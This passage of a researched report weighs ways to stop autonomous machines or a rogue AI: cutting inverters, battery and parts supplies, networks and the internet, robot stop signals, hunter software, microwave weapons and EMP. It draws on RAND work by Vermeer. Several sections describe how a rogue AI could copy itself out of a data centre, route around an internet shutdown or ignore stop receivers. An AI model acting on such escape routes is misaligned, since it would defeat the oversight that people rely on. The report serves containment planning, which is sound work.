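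This weakens the claim about hidden radios but doesn't disprove it. Thirty inverters is a small sample of the millions in use, and the findings that pv magazine and Groom describe concern inverters, while part of the original claim was about batteries. Whether the radios exist also matters less than it might seem, because manufacturers can reach most inverters through the remote access they openly build in for updates and maintenance.

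### Who could give the order

Control over inverters is concentrated. China had about 80% of the world's inverter manufacturing capacity in 2025, according to *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity*, an International Energy Agency commentary by Levi, Paoli and colleagues. EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, estimates that Chinese companies account for 55% of inverter shipments worldwide. Online platforms concentrate control even further. The security company Bitdefender found weaknesses in the platforms of Deye and Solarman. Its *60 Hurts per Second* links these platforms to 195 GW of solar power, about a fifth of the world's total.

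A government that wanted to switch off its own population's inverters would need the manufacturers to cooperate. Chinese companies have supplied about 70% of Europe's inverters in recent years, so governments there would mostly have to ask companies in a rival country. American officials might have an easier time with homes, because most US home inverters come from Enphase, an American company, and SolarEdge, an Israeli one, according to Canary Media's *Trump admin bans ‘new’ foreign-made inverters*. It is unclear whether any law would let them order such a shutdown.

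Governments are currently more worried that someone else will shut inverters down remotely. On 28 July, the US telecoms regulator, the FCC (2026), placed foreign-made inverters on its list of security risks, citing a government finding that foreign companies could turn them off. New models of listed equipment cannot get the authorisation they need. The European Union has stopped funding projects that use Chinese inverters. Kleine Zeitung's *PV-Branche sieht EU-Regeln für Wechselrichter aus China als Ausbauhürde* quotes a European Commission spokesperson warning that remote shutdowns could cause nationwide blackouts. Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reports that the Commission refused in September to delay the phase-out, but *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a draft that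 might target particular companies instead of whole countries.

In August the FCC narrowed its rule to inverters that work alongside the grid and can accept a remote connection. It accepted the Department of War's reasoning that inverters unable to connect to the grid pose only a local risk. That makes sense for protecting the grid, but those inverters matter most for stopping machines because a blackout doesn't affect them.

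Replacing Chinese inverters is also most expensive for the homes that might keep their power in a blackout. Levi and colleagues estimate that for small systems in Europe, buying from a supplier in a country the EU considers safer adds around 3–4% to the total cost with a common type of inverter. It adds about 20% with hybrid inverters, which can manage a battery as well as panels, and with microinverters, which sit behind individual panels. Households that want backup power therefore have a strong reason to keep buying Chinese models.

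Remote shutdown would help in the invented region but would not be enough by itself. If one order shut down generation at 70% of the 5,000 homes, the other 1,500 would still produce 30 MWh on a good day, about 25 times what the drones need. Two rounds of inspections, each shutting down generation at 90% of the remaining homes, would leave 15 homes producing enough for about a quarter of the fleet's flights.

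Manufacturers would have to send the command to switch off inverters before the blackout began, because many home internet connections fail soon after the electricity does, and an offline inverter cannot receive the command. This would also give owners time to disconnect their inverters from the internet.

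## Cutting off batteries and parts

Even if a drone can recharge from rooftop solar panels or a generator, its battery and bearings eventually wear out, or it crashes or someone shoots it down. A government that can't find every small source of electricity might therefore try to cut off replacements by blocking deliveries of batteries and parts or collecting those already in the region. How well this works depends on how long the existing machines and spares last and whether anyone can find more.

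### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the invented region's 1,000 drones. A flow is an amount per day or per year, such as the number of drones that crash. A blockade stops a flow and leaves the stock where it is. A simple formula gives the time until the stock runs out:

time to exhaustion = stock ÷ (losses − resupply)

If the region loses 50 drones a day and receives 20 replacements, the fleet shrinks by 30 a day and lasts 33 days. With 50 replacements a day it lasts indefinitely. When replacements nearly match losses, a little more smuggling makes the fleet last much longer. With 40 replacements a day it lasts 100 days, and with 49 it lasts 1,000 days.

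The rate of losses matters as much as the blockade. At 50 losses a day, a perfect blockade eliminates a fleet of 1,000 drones in 20 days. If nobody is shooting at the drones and only two a day crash, it takes 500 days.

Spare parts delay the effect of a cutoff. Suppose workshops build 50 drones a day, enough to replace losses, and have enough parts for 60 days of production. After the last delivery, the fleet stays at full strength for 60 days and then disappears over the next 20.

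The formula also assumes that losses stay at 50 a day as the fleet shrinks. More often, fewer drones in the air means fewer losses. If the region loses 5% of its remaining drones each day and receives 20 replacements, the fleet never falls below 400, because 5% of 400 is 20. On day 33, when the simple formula predicts that none are left, about 510 would remain.

### Who makes the parts

War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026) divides a quadcopter into eight groups of parts: airframe, radio link, payload, flight stack (the hardware and software that control flight), battery, camera, rotors and motors, and navigation. A legged robot needs similar parts and many more motors. Companies in many countries assemble these parts, but the materials in them come from far fewer places.

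China made well over 80% of the world's lithium-ion batteries in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) commentary *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026). The European Union and the United States made most of the rest. China's share is even higher for some of the materials used in the cathode, or positive electrode, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025).

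Most drone motors contain strong permanent magnets made from rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are hard to separate from one another. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* finds that China's share rises at each step from the mine to the finished magnet. China also dominates gallium, a metal used in power electronics and radio chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to US but licensing remains*.

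| Part or material | China's share of world production |
|---|---|
| Lithium-ion batteries, all uses | well over 80% (2025) |
| Cathode precursors and lithium iron phosphate cathode material | 95% or more (2024) |
| Sintered permanent magnets | 94% (2024) |
| Refined rare earths for magnets | 91% (2024) |
| Mined rare earths for magnets | 60% (2024) |
| Gallium | 99% (2024) |

Comparable figures for complete drone motors are hard to find. Digital Camera World's *A US drone company is expanding amid the DJI drone ban* states that most drones have Chinese motors and batteries, and that about 90% of the magnets in drone motors are Chinese. A workshop can wind a motor's copper coils but would struggle to make the magnets.

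Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced processors, including those that NVIDIA designs for robots, but the simple chips that keep a quadcopter level come from factories in many countries. Cars and washing machines use similar chips. The US Defense Department stopped buying drones with Chinese flight stacks in 2020, and War on the Rocks now counts 17 American companies that make flight stacks.

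### How fast batteries wear out

Engineers measure battery wear in cycles. One cycle is a full discharge and recharge, or several partial ones that add up to the same amount. Each cycle slightly reduces how much charge the battery can hold, and by convention a battery is worn out when it can hold only 80% of its original charge. Lightweight drone batteries commonly reach that point after a few hundred cycles.

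life in days = rated cycles ÷ cycles per day

A battery that lasts 500 cycles wears out in 100 days at the fleet's rate of five full-battery flights a day, and would last 500 days at one flight a day.

Battery wear alone would shorten a drone fleet's flights long before it stopped them. A drone that flew for 24 minutes on a new battery would still fly for about 19 minutes at 80% capacity, and its operator could keep using that battery for weeks or months.

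To keep all 1,000 batteries in good condition, the fleet would need about 10 new ones a day. If they weighed as much per watt-hour as Spot's battery, those 10 would weigh 19 kg, light enough to carry in a suitcase. Together they would hold 2 kWh, so a 60 kWh electric car battery would contain enough cells for a month of replacements.

### Cars, tools and phones

That makes salvage the main weakness of a ban on new batteries. The IEA forecasts that the number of electric cars worldwide will grow more than sixfold between 2025 and 2035, to 510 million. This implies that there were at most 85 million in 2025, or about one for every 100 people. At that rate the region would have 10,000 electric cars, and four of them would hold more energy than all the drones' batteries combined.

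A drone empties its battery in under half an hour, so it needs cells that can discharge quickly, like those in cordless tools. Phone and laptop cells are designed to last all day and would overheat or lose voltage if drained that fast. Car cells can often deliver enough power, but they sit in large sealed modules that are dangerous to open. More than half of the world's electric car batteries use lithium iron phosphate, which is cheaper than other chemistries but weighs more for the same energy, so a drone using them would have shorter flights.

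Collecting every usable battery would mean searching the whole region. The estimate below covers a fairly wealthy population of one million people. Its figures are assumptions that could easily be wrong by half, except for the number of cars, which follows from the IEA's forecast, and the 5,000 homes with solar panels.

| Devices | Number | Energy in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earphones, watches, toothbrushes, toys | 3 million | 2 Wh | 6 MWh |
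| Phones, including old ones in drawers | 1.5 million | 15 Wh | 22.5 MWh |
| Laptops and tablets | 800,000 | 45 Wh | 36 MWh |
| Packs for cordless tools and vacuum cleaners | 500,000 | 70 Wh | 35 MWh |
| Electric bicycles and scooters | 30,000 | 450 Wh | 13.5 MWh |
| Electric cars | 10,000 | 60 kWh | 600 MWh |
| Home batteries | 5,000 | 10 kWh | 50 MWh |
| All devices | about 5.8 million | | about 763 MWh |

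Phones, computers and small gadgets make up about 90% of the devices but hold less than a tenth of the energy. Electric cars hold nearly four-fifths of it. That fits the IEA's figures for new batteries worldwide in 2025, when more than 70% went into electric vehicles and less than 5% into portable electronics.

A million people live in roughly 400,000 households, each with about 15 of these devices. The 50 inspection teams could visit every solar home in five days, but they would need 400 days to visit every household, even if searching a home for batteries took no longer than disconnecting its solar panels. Finishing in five days would take 4,000 teams.

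The government could ignore the phones and concentrate on cars and tools. Cars are easy to find because most countries register them, but tool batteries are harder to find because they are small enough to keep in a drawer. If the teams collected 99% of the tool packs, the remaining 5,000 would contain enough cells for 1,750 drone batteries. At 10 a day, these would supply the fleet for almost six months.

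Salvage works less well on an industrial scale. Ukraine plans to build more than 7 million drones in 2026. If each had a 0.2 kWh battery, they would need 1.4 GWh of cells, the amount in about 23,000 electric cars. Salvagers would have to take apart about 64 cars every day, test the cells and weld them into packs.

### One company loses its battery supplier

The closest real case of autonomous machines losing their battery supply involves Skydio, an American company whose drones use onboard AI to fly themselves. On 10 October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio over arms sales to Taiwan, Kyiv Post reports. Skydio's only battery supplier was a subsidiary of the Japanese company TDK in the Chinese city of Dongguan. According to DIGITIMES, the Chinese government made the subsidiary stop supplying Skydio before it could arrange another supplier.

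Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, told customers that the company would ration batteries to one per drone. In *China's Sanctions on Skydio*, he said batteries were one of the few components the company had not yet moved out of China. Skydio had a "substantial stock" of them and was already developing other suppliers, but did not expect deliveries from those suppliers until the following spring. Export Compliance Daily (2024) dates his statement to 30 October, so the sanctions affected customers within 20 days.

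Skydio kept delivering drones, and by May 2025 it had shipped its 55,000th and was supplying a new batch to the US Army, according to ASDNews' *Skydio Delivers the 1st Systems for Tranche 2 of the US Army* (2025). Bry said the company was making more than 1,000 drones a month in Defence Industry Europe's *Skydio delivers first batch of X10D drones to U.S. Army*. It had presumably found other batteries by then.

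So the sanctions mostly reduced customers' flying time. A police force with several batteries can charge some while it uses another, but with only one it has to wait for each recharge. One battery each would be enough for the region's drones, which make five flights a day. If a flight takes 30 minutes and a recharge 90, a drone can make all five within 10 hours.

Replacing Chinese cells with American ones is taking much longer than the few months Skydio needed. *Global Ordnance and Sparkz target US drone battery production in 2027* (Singsit, 2026) reports a deal to make battery packs for the US military's drones. 6K Energy expects to start supplying cathode material for drone batteries in early 2028, more than three years after the sanctions, according to *6K Energy Secures 7-Year Agreement to Supply CRG Defense with Battery Materials*. Skydio plans to invest $3.5 billion in American manufacturing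 over five years, and *California drone maker to spend billions of dollars as it expands manufacturing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) links the plan to the company's effort to stop depending on Chinese suppliers.

### China's export controls

China has also restricted whole categories of goods. Most of its measures require exporters to get a licence, so the government can refuse some buyers and approve others. The status of these measures varied in early December 2026.

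| Goods | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | ban suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Seven rare earths and magnets containing them | April 2025 | licences required |
| More rare earths, high-energy batteries, battery materials and factory equipment | October 2025 | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Drone engines, larger motors, autopilots and radios | October 2026 | licences required since 18 November |

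The suspensions leave many restrictions in place. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), points out that exporters still need licences and may not supply the US military. Pitts, writing in the mining trade press, notes that the April 2025 controls on heavy rare earths stayed fully active during the truce. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that in November China extended its pause on the October 2025 measures by only two months while it negotiated a longer deal with the United States.

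The April 2025 controls had the fastest effect. Exports of the restricted metals and magnets fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or briefly closed factories. China then granted licences, and exports recovered within months. According to S&P Global, China exported 57,392 tonnes of rare earth magnets in 2025, only 1.3% less than in 2024. Even this short interruption stopped some factories, presumably because they kept few magnets in stock.

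A larger stockpile would reduce that weakness cheaply. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's worth of their at-risk imports of the rare earths used in magnets for a net operating cost of around $200 million. A blockade would then have to last more than a year before those factories ran short.

The October 2025 battery controls never took effect because China suspended them a day before they were due to begin, according to Lau's *China Suspends Export Controls On Lithium-batteries And Artificial Graphite Anode Materials* (2025). They would have covered only finished batteries that store at least 300 Wh per kilogram, according to Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies* (2025). Spot's battery stores little more than a third of that per kilogram, so the controls would not have blocked replacements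 for similar robot batteries. The controls on materials and equipment would have been more disruptive, because battery factories in other countries depend on those supplies from China.

The newest rules also miss most small drones. El Español's *China restringe la exportación de componentes para drones* (2026) gives the thresholds for electric motors as at least 48 volts, 3 kW and 3 kW per kilogram. A drone that draws 400 W in flight needs only about 100 W from each of its four motors. Even if a motor briefly needed five times as much, it would be far below the 3 kW threshold.

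### Ukraine makes more of its own parts

Ukraine has had to replace Chinese parts while fighting a war. Kyiv Post's *US-China Trade Fight Hits Drones, Impacting Ukraine* cites a Bloomberg report that by December 2024 Chinese companies were cutting sales of motors, batteries and flight controllers to Europe and the United States. A Ukrainian industry figure says in Euromaidan Press' *China blocks Ukraine's last drone supply route* (2025) that by October 2025 China had also begun blocking sales to Poland and the Baltic states because they passed parts on to Ukraine.

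China's share of Ukraine's direct imports of drone parts fell from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026. Ukraine's dependence on Chinese parts has fallen by less, according to UA.News' *China's share of direct drone parts supplies falls to 28%*, because many parts declared as Polish or Czech were probably made in China. If so, Chinese parts were still passing through Poland after the reported block.

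Ukraine now makes some drone parts that it used to import. The drone maker Vyriy bought nearly 90% of its components from China three years ago and now gets 70–80% from Ukraine. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying *The New York Times*, reported in March 2026 that workshops were producing circuit boards that Ukraine had mostly imported a year earlier. But a new part can cause other delays. Manufacturers told RBC-Ukraine that changing a single component often means retesting the drone and adapting its software.

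The parts that go into drone components have been harder to replace. Yaroslav Azhniuk, who runs the drone company The Fourth Law, estimates in Defense Daily's *Ukrainian Defense Companies Moving To All Domestic Production Of Components* that Ukraine makes 80–90% of components such as motors, frames and radios. The battery cells and camera sensors still come from China. Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million thermal sensors a year, and Europe makes about 600,000, which would last less than two months.

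Ukraine could do without Chinese parts altogether, but Western equivalents would be more expensive. Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries told the *Taipei Times*, which UA.News cites, that they could raise costs by up to 60% and reduce production by a similar proportion. CNA's *China's grip on drone components complicates Europe's defence self-reliance* reports that in April 2026 the European Commission relaxed the rules on a defence loan so that Ukraine could buy drones with more foreign components, accepting that Ukrainian and European manufacturers couldn't supply enough in time.

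The restrictions have caused delays and higher costs for about two years without stopping production. But China never tried to cut Ukraine off completely, and doing so would probably have reduced output much more.

### Russia buys from someone else

Western sanctions on Russia have not kept foreign parts out of its drones. The War & Sanctions database lists chips from American, European and Asian companies in Russian drones built after the sanctions began. Many are ordinary commercial chips, which dealers in other countries can buy and resell. A chip weighs a few grams, so one parcel can hold enough for hundreds of drones.

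Russia has also switched suppliers. By early 2025, 80% of the electronics in its drones came from China, according to a NATO assessment cited by Euromaidan Press. This dependence is expensive, as Russia paid roughly 300% more than other buyers for Chinese war materials in 2025, according to a Kyiv School of Economics finding reported in HeadTopics' German repost *„Wir danken China für die neuen Exportbeschränkungen“*. The repost also mentions a Chinese dealer who shipped drone engines to Russia labelled as industrial cooling equipment.

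The sanctions have produced no visible fall in output. Ukraine's prime minister said Russia could launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November 2026, compared with the 530 it fired in August. The November figure is a capacity rather than a count of launches, so the real increase may be smaller. China's new controls cover jet engines, but The Kyiv Independent's *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones* reports that they leave out navigation modules, anti-jamming antennas and other parts found in Russian drones.

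### Slower than a blackout, but harder to escape?

Cutting off parts works more slowly than cutting off electricity. A blackout stops an unprotected data centre at once. When Skydio lost its battery supplier, its customers noticed after 20 days, and the company never stopped making drones. A ban on parts would hardly affect a data centre for years. If 10% of its servers failed each year and nobody replaced them, about a third would still be running after ten years.

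Whether a parts cutoff is harder to escape than a power cut depends on the part and how many the machines need. The case that it is harder is strongest for magnets and battery cells, as long as the target is an industry. An intact grid can restart within a day, but a new rare earth mine takes about eight years on average. Magnet factories are an even narrower bottleneck. By 2035, planned magnet production outside China will reach only about a third of the mine output expected outside China, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*.

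Cutting off batteries and parts is much less effective against a fleet as small as the region's. A thousand drones can run on salvaged cells and a suitcase of smuggled ones. Magnets hardly wear out, so a mechanic can take them from crashed drones or old appliances. A ban on new magnets therefore mainly limits how many extra machines anyone can build.

The claim is false for frames, propellers and circuit boards, because Ukrainian companies learned to make them within one to three years. It is also false for ordinary chips, which are too small and too common to stop at a border. The most advanced processors are a better target because so few factories make them, but a drone without one can use a simpler computer.

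Few governments could use this method. China could withhold cells and magnets from most of the world, but no other country could do the same to China. The method would also be costly. The IEA calculates that if China fully enforced its rare earth controls, $6.5 trillion a year of production in other countries would be at risk, mostly in industries unrelated to drones.

Each cutoff also makes the next one less effective. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan redesigned products and reduced its demand for the metals by 30%. In June 2026 the G7 countries agreed that by 2030 no single country outside the group should control more than 60% of their supply, BOFIT (2026) reports. A government that wants to keep cutoffs available for an emergency therefore has a reason not to use them in trade disputes.

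## Disabling network connections and devices

Cutting a robot fleet's communications takes effect at once, while cutting off its supply of parts takes weeks or months. Unlike shutting off power, it also leaves homes and hospitals with electricity. But the robots can still run on their batteries, so what they do next depends on how their designers prepared them for losing contact.

### What each machine loses

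Disconnecting a data centre's fibre-optic cables confines the software running there but does not stop it. The software can no longer answer users, act on computers outside the building or copy itself to them, but a training run that uses only computers inside the building can continue.

Disconnecting the cables is therefore a useful first step before a power cut. It would prevent most of the copying that the invented region's data centre could otherwise do on its backup generators, which would run long enough to send more than a hundred copies of a model abroad. Staff would also have to find the slower connections, because a satellite or mobile link that carries 100 megabits a second could still send a one-terabyte model out of the building in about 22 hours.

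Robots that depend on a remote link stop working when it is cut, unless they have a fallback. Those with onboard computing carry on with their last task, but operators can no longer correct their mistakes, give them a new task or send a stop command, which is the gentlest way to stop them.

Many robots don't use the public network. A small drone's handheld controller communicates directly with the aircraft over several kilometres, so switching off every mobile phone mast in the region would not affect the link. Satellite terminals also bypass local masts.

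Disabling devices is harder than disabling networks. A phone company can refuse service to a phone, but the phone's processor still works and can exchange files with nearby devices over Wi-Fi or a cable. Nobody could quickly collect the region's millions of phones, laptops and routers. A blackout disables some of this equipment, shutting down home routers immediately and phone masts when their backup batteries run out.

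### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, although nothing was wrong with their batteries.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. When the software's confidence is low, it sends a request to a remote assistant, and the car waits for the answer. The assistant can confirm that it is safe to go but does not drive the car. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days. During the blackout, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog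 built up.

Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, and the company suspended its service at 5:55 pm.

The filing counts 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per car. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so flat batteries can't have been the main cause. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve cars 62 times. The article also refers to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", but that figure matches the number of stops, not cars.

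The reason the answers took so long is less clear. Experts told Axios they suspected the blackout's disruption of mobile phone service. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* said that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. The January filing's account of the blackout attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention connectivity. Both problems may have contributed, and the timing fits both explanations, since phone masts can run on batteries for a few hours before they fail.

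A shortage of remote staff can stop cars even if every connection works. When requests exceed what the staff can handle, the average wait settles at

waiting time = cars ÷ answers per minute − driving time between requests

Suppose 829 cars share staff who can give 50 answers a minute. If each car drives for 20 minutes between requests, the staff keep up. If each drives for 10 minutes, a request takes about 6.6 minutes to answer, and 40% of the cars are stopped at any moment. These rates are invented, but the real ratio of staff to cars was low. KQED reports that in March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country.

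The stalled cars hindered emergency services during the blackout. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked the road to the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

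Some of the stopped cars also blocked each other. In a commentary for Stanford CIS, a centre that studies law and technology, Bryant Walker Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

Losing the network completely would have made the cars harder to clear. SFMTA explains that firefighters first try to direct a stopped car with hand signals, then contact the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control to the firefighters. Without a connection, firefighters could only use hand signals or have the car towed.

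Waymo has since reduced this weakness by making it possible to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests for remote help at dark traffic signals. The company's Chinmay Jain says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at these signals. But the cars have to receive notice of the outage over the network, so some might still stop and wait if the network failed first.

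Waymo also began recalling cars at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. In a blackout of several days, the cars would have run short of energy too, but communication delays stopped many of them within hours.

### Attack drones that finish on their own

Many small attack drones in Ukraine can keep steering towards a target after jamming or a hill breaks their link to the pilot. The pilot flies the drone by video and picks a target on the screen. A computer on the drone then tracks the target in the camera image and guides the drone to it. The Fourth Law, Yaroslav Azhniuk's company, makes guidance modules of this type.

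The computer needs to fly the drone alone for only a short time. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 25 seconds. Jamming can work if it breaks the link before the pilot has chosen a target, but it does little afterwards. Some pilots avoid jamming by controlling the drone through an optical fibre that unwinds behind it. Neither kind of drone needs a phone mast or an internet connection near the target.

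Without a link, the drone still can't do much of what the pilot does. The pilot can't tell it that the target has moved behind a building, that the vehicle on the screen is a decoy, or that friendly soldiers have arrived. The drone also can't report whether it hit anything, so the pilot may have to send a second drone to look. Long-range drones can follow a stored route to a fixed site such as a refinery, but finding a moving vehicle without a person's help is much harder. Better onboard computers will probably reduce these limits.

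Russian authorities have repeatedly shut down mobile internet in parts of the country since 2025, saying that Ukrainian drones can use it. Ukraine's long-range attacks have continued. The shutdowns may have caused some drones to miss their targets, but evidently most had another way to navigate.

Waymo's cars were more sophisticated than these drones but stopped more easily, because a taxi company would rather have a car wait than risk a collision. An army accepts that some of its drones will hit the wrong thing. Cutting communications therefore works best against machines whose makers put safety first, which are rarely the ones people most urgently need to stop.

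### Robots that stop on a signal

Governments could require robots to carry equipment for stopping them safely. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) list this as an example policy, not a firm recommendation, in the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*. They worry that a hostile state, or an AI system as capable as a person at any intellectual task, might hijack large numbers of civilian robots through a shared security flaw. The paper doesn't cover robots that an enemy builds for war.

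One example policy would give mobile robots a radio receiver that responds to warning signals from sensitive places, such as oil refineries. The same receiver could tell a malfunctioning robot where to shut down. In the paper's ranking, the robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go to a safe place and wait for repair. San Francisco's blocked intersections show that stopping on the spot isn't always safe.

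The policies also ban wireless signals from anyone except authorised controllers and require robots to receive software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. These measures would make it harder to hijack a fleet by radio. However, if a power cut shut down the charging stations, robots with charge left could keep moving but could not receive a security fix.

A stop signal works only if the robot receives and obeys it. Jamming could block the signal. A hijacker who controlled the robot's software might make it ignore the receiver, unless the receiver could cut the motors through a separate circuit. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that malicious builders could leave out required features and that inspecting so many robots would be difficult.

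Designers could instead make a robot that keeps moving only while it receives a regular signal. Jamming or a network outage would then stop it. But an accidental outage would also stop every robot of that kind, including any delivering medicine.

### Shutting down the internet

Cutting communications worldwide would be much harder. In his study of global measures, Vermeer examined whether the United States could shut down the internet to stop a rogue AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. He considered attacking traffic routing, domain name lookup, and the physical connections between networks.

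The internet consists of separately run networks. Each one uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses its neighbours can reach through it. If the largest networks, called Tier 1 providers, withdrew all their announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all of these companies. Many of them are probably based abroad, and no official list of them exists. Monitoring systems might detect the change and reverse it automatically. A capable AI could also set up routes through smaller networks.

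A newer security system for BGP relies on digital certificates, and revoking the right ones could make other networks reject a provider's routes. But few networks use it. In a 2022 survey of companies interested in routing security, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version.

Shutting down one country's routes is much easier than shutting down the whole internet. In January 2011, Egypt's internet providers withdrew almost all of their routes on the government's orders, and access didn't return for about five days. The shutdown was easier because the government had only a handful of large providers to order. The invented region would be more like Egypt than like the whole internet, although satellite links would remain.

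The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as website addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this might make DNS an easier target than routing. But nearly 2,000 copies of the root servers operate around the world, and many other computers store recent answers, so most lookups might keep working for about a day. Software that already has a numerical address doesn't need DNS. Shutting DNS down might therefore hinder people more than it would hinder a rogue AI.

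The physical connections are the hardest to cut. The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Large companies also have private cables that bypass the exchanges, and satellites would keep working. Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time.

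A partial disconnection could still slow a rogue AI's spread. At 10 megabits a second, a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days to copy. Existing copies would be less affected, because they can coordinate through short messages that need very little bandwidth.

All three measures would at best contain a rogue AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy, and without the internet they would struggle to coordinate the search. Vermeer also expects a shutdown to disrupt payments, public safety and industrial control systems.

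### Using software against software

The same study considers using other software to remove a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would be programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing capacity that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than an EMP or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. Both would need advanced hacking abilities. Restricting a hunter AI enough to keep it under control might leave it too weak to win, but without restrictions it might become a second rogue AI. The hunter's main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on hacked computers.

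These programs need electricity and a network to reach their target, so a blackout or internet shutdown would stop them too. In Vermeer's example of a combined strategy, people release them first, then shut down the internet to limit further spread, and keep EMP as a last resort.

### Microwave weapons

A high-power microwave weapon sends out a burst of radio waves that induces damaging or disruptive voltages in a drone's electronics. Unlike a gun, it can disable several drones with one burst if they are all in its beam. It works on drones that jamming doesn't affect because it acts on their circuits rather than their radio link.

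Early tests look promising at short range. The British government announced in April 2025 that soldiers had used a prototype with a range of up to a kilometre to bring down two drone swarms. The American company Epirus says its Leonidas weapon disabled 49 drones with a single pulse in a demonstration that August. Both results come from organisations with an interest in the weapons' success, and drones are easier to disable on a test range than in battle.

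Distance and shielding limit these weapons. The electric field weakens in inverse proportion to distance, so the field reaching a drone one kilometre away is a tenth as strong as it would be at 100 metres. If a metal casing reduced the field inside a drone to a tenth, a weapon that normally worked at one kilometre would work only within 100 metres. Gaps in the casing for cameras, antennas and motor wires would let in more of the field.

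A microwave weapon with a one-kilometre range that could turn in every direction would protect about 3 square kilometres. Covering a hypothetical region of 10,000 square kilometres would take more than 3,000 of them. A few could guard places where drones might try to charge, but they would also endanger other electronics in the beam. Vermeer left microwave weapons out of his main analysis because they would be hard to use on a global scale.

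### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the ground can affect electronics over a much larger area. Vermeer focuses on the first and fastest part of the resulting electromagnetic pulse. A slower part can damage long power lines and grid equipment.

At its strongest, the fast pulse produces a field of about 50,000 volts per metre. For a short wire, a simple estimate is

voltage = field strength × length of wire

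A one-centimetre antenna would therefore receive 500 volts, which could permanently damage small electronic components. Longer wires generally pick up more energy. Buildings weaken the field, and a windowless building with metal siding would reduce it about tenfold.

| Location | Field strength | Estimated voltage in a 1 cm antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, at peak strength | 50,000 volts per metre | 500 V |
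| Outdoors, at 75% of peak | 37,500 volts per metre | 375 V |
| Windowless metal-clad building, peak field outside | 5,000 volts per metre | 50 V |
| The same building, 75% of peak outside | 3,750 volts per metre | 37.5 V |

Vermeer gives the peak figures and the tenfold reduction, and the other values follow from them. These figures don't predict whether a particular device would fail, which depends on its wiring, position and protection against static electricity, and on whether it was switched on. Vermeer argues that nobody could know the overall effect without setting off a real pulse.

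A single explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would receive less than half the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres would receive more than 75% of the peak. Covering the 48 adjoining US states at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. A bigger bomb wouldn't help much, because above a certain size the field stops growing. A higher explosion would widen the area but weaken the field. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long.

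One explosion would easily cover the invented region, whose area of 100,000 square kilometres equals that of a circle with a radius of about 178 kilometres. It might damage solar inverters that a blackout leaves running, because they connect to long cables. But the data centre's walls could protect its servers, and a steel shipping container could protect a stock of drones. The explosion might damage phones and home computers more than the machines people wanted to stop.

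Vermeer sets four conditions for using EMP against a rogue AI. The pulse must damage enough of the electronics the AI depends on. The United States must have enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them. The attack must hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers must not mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

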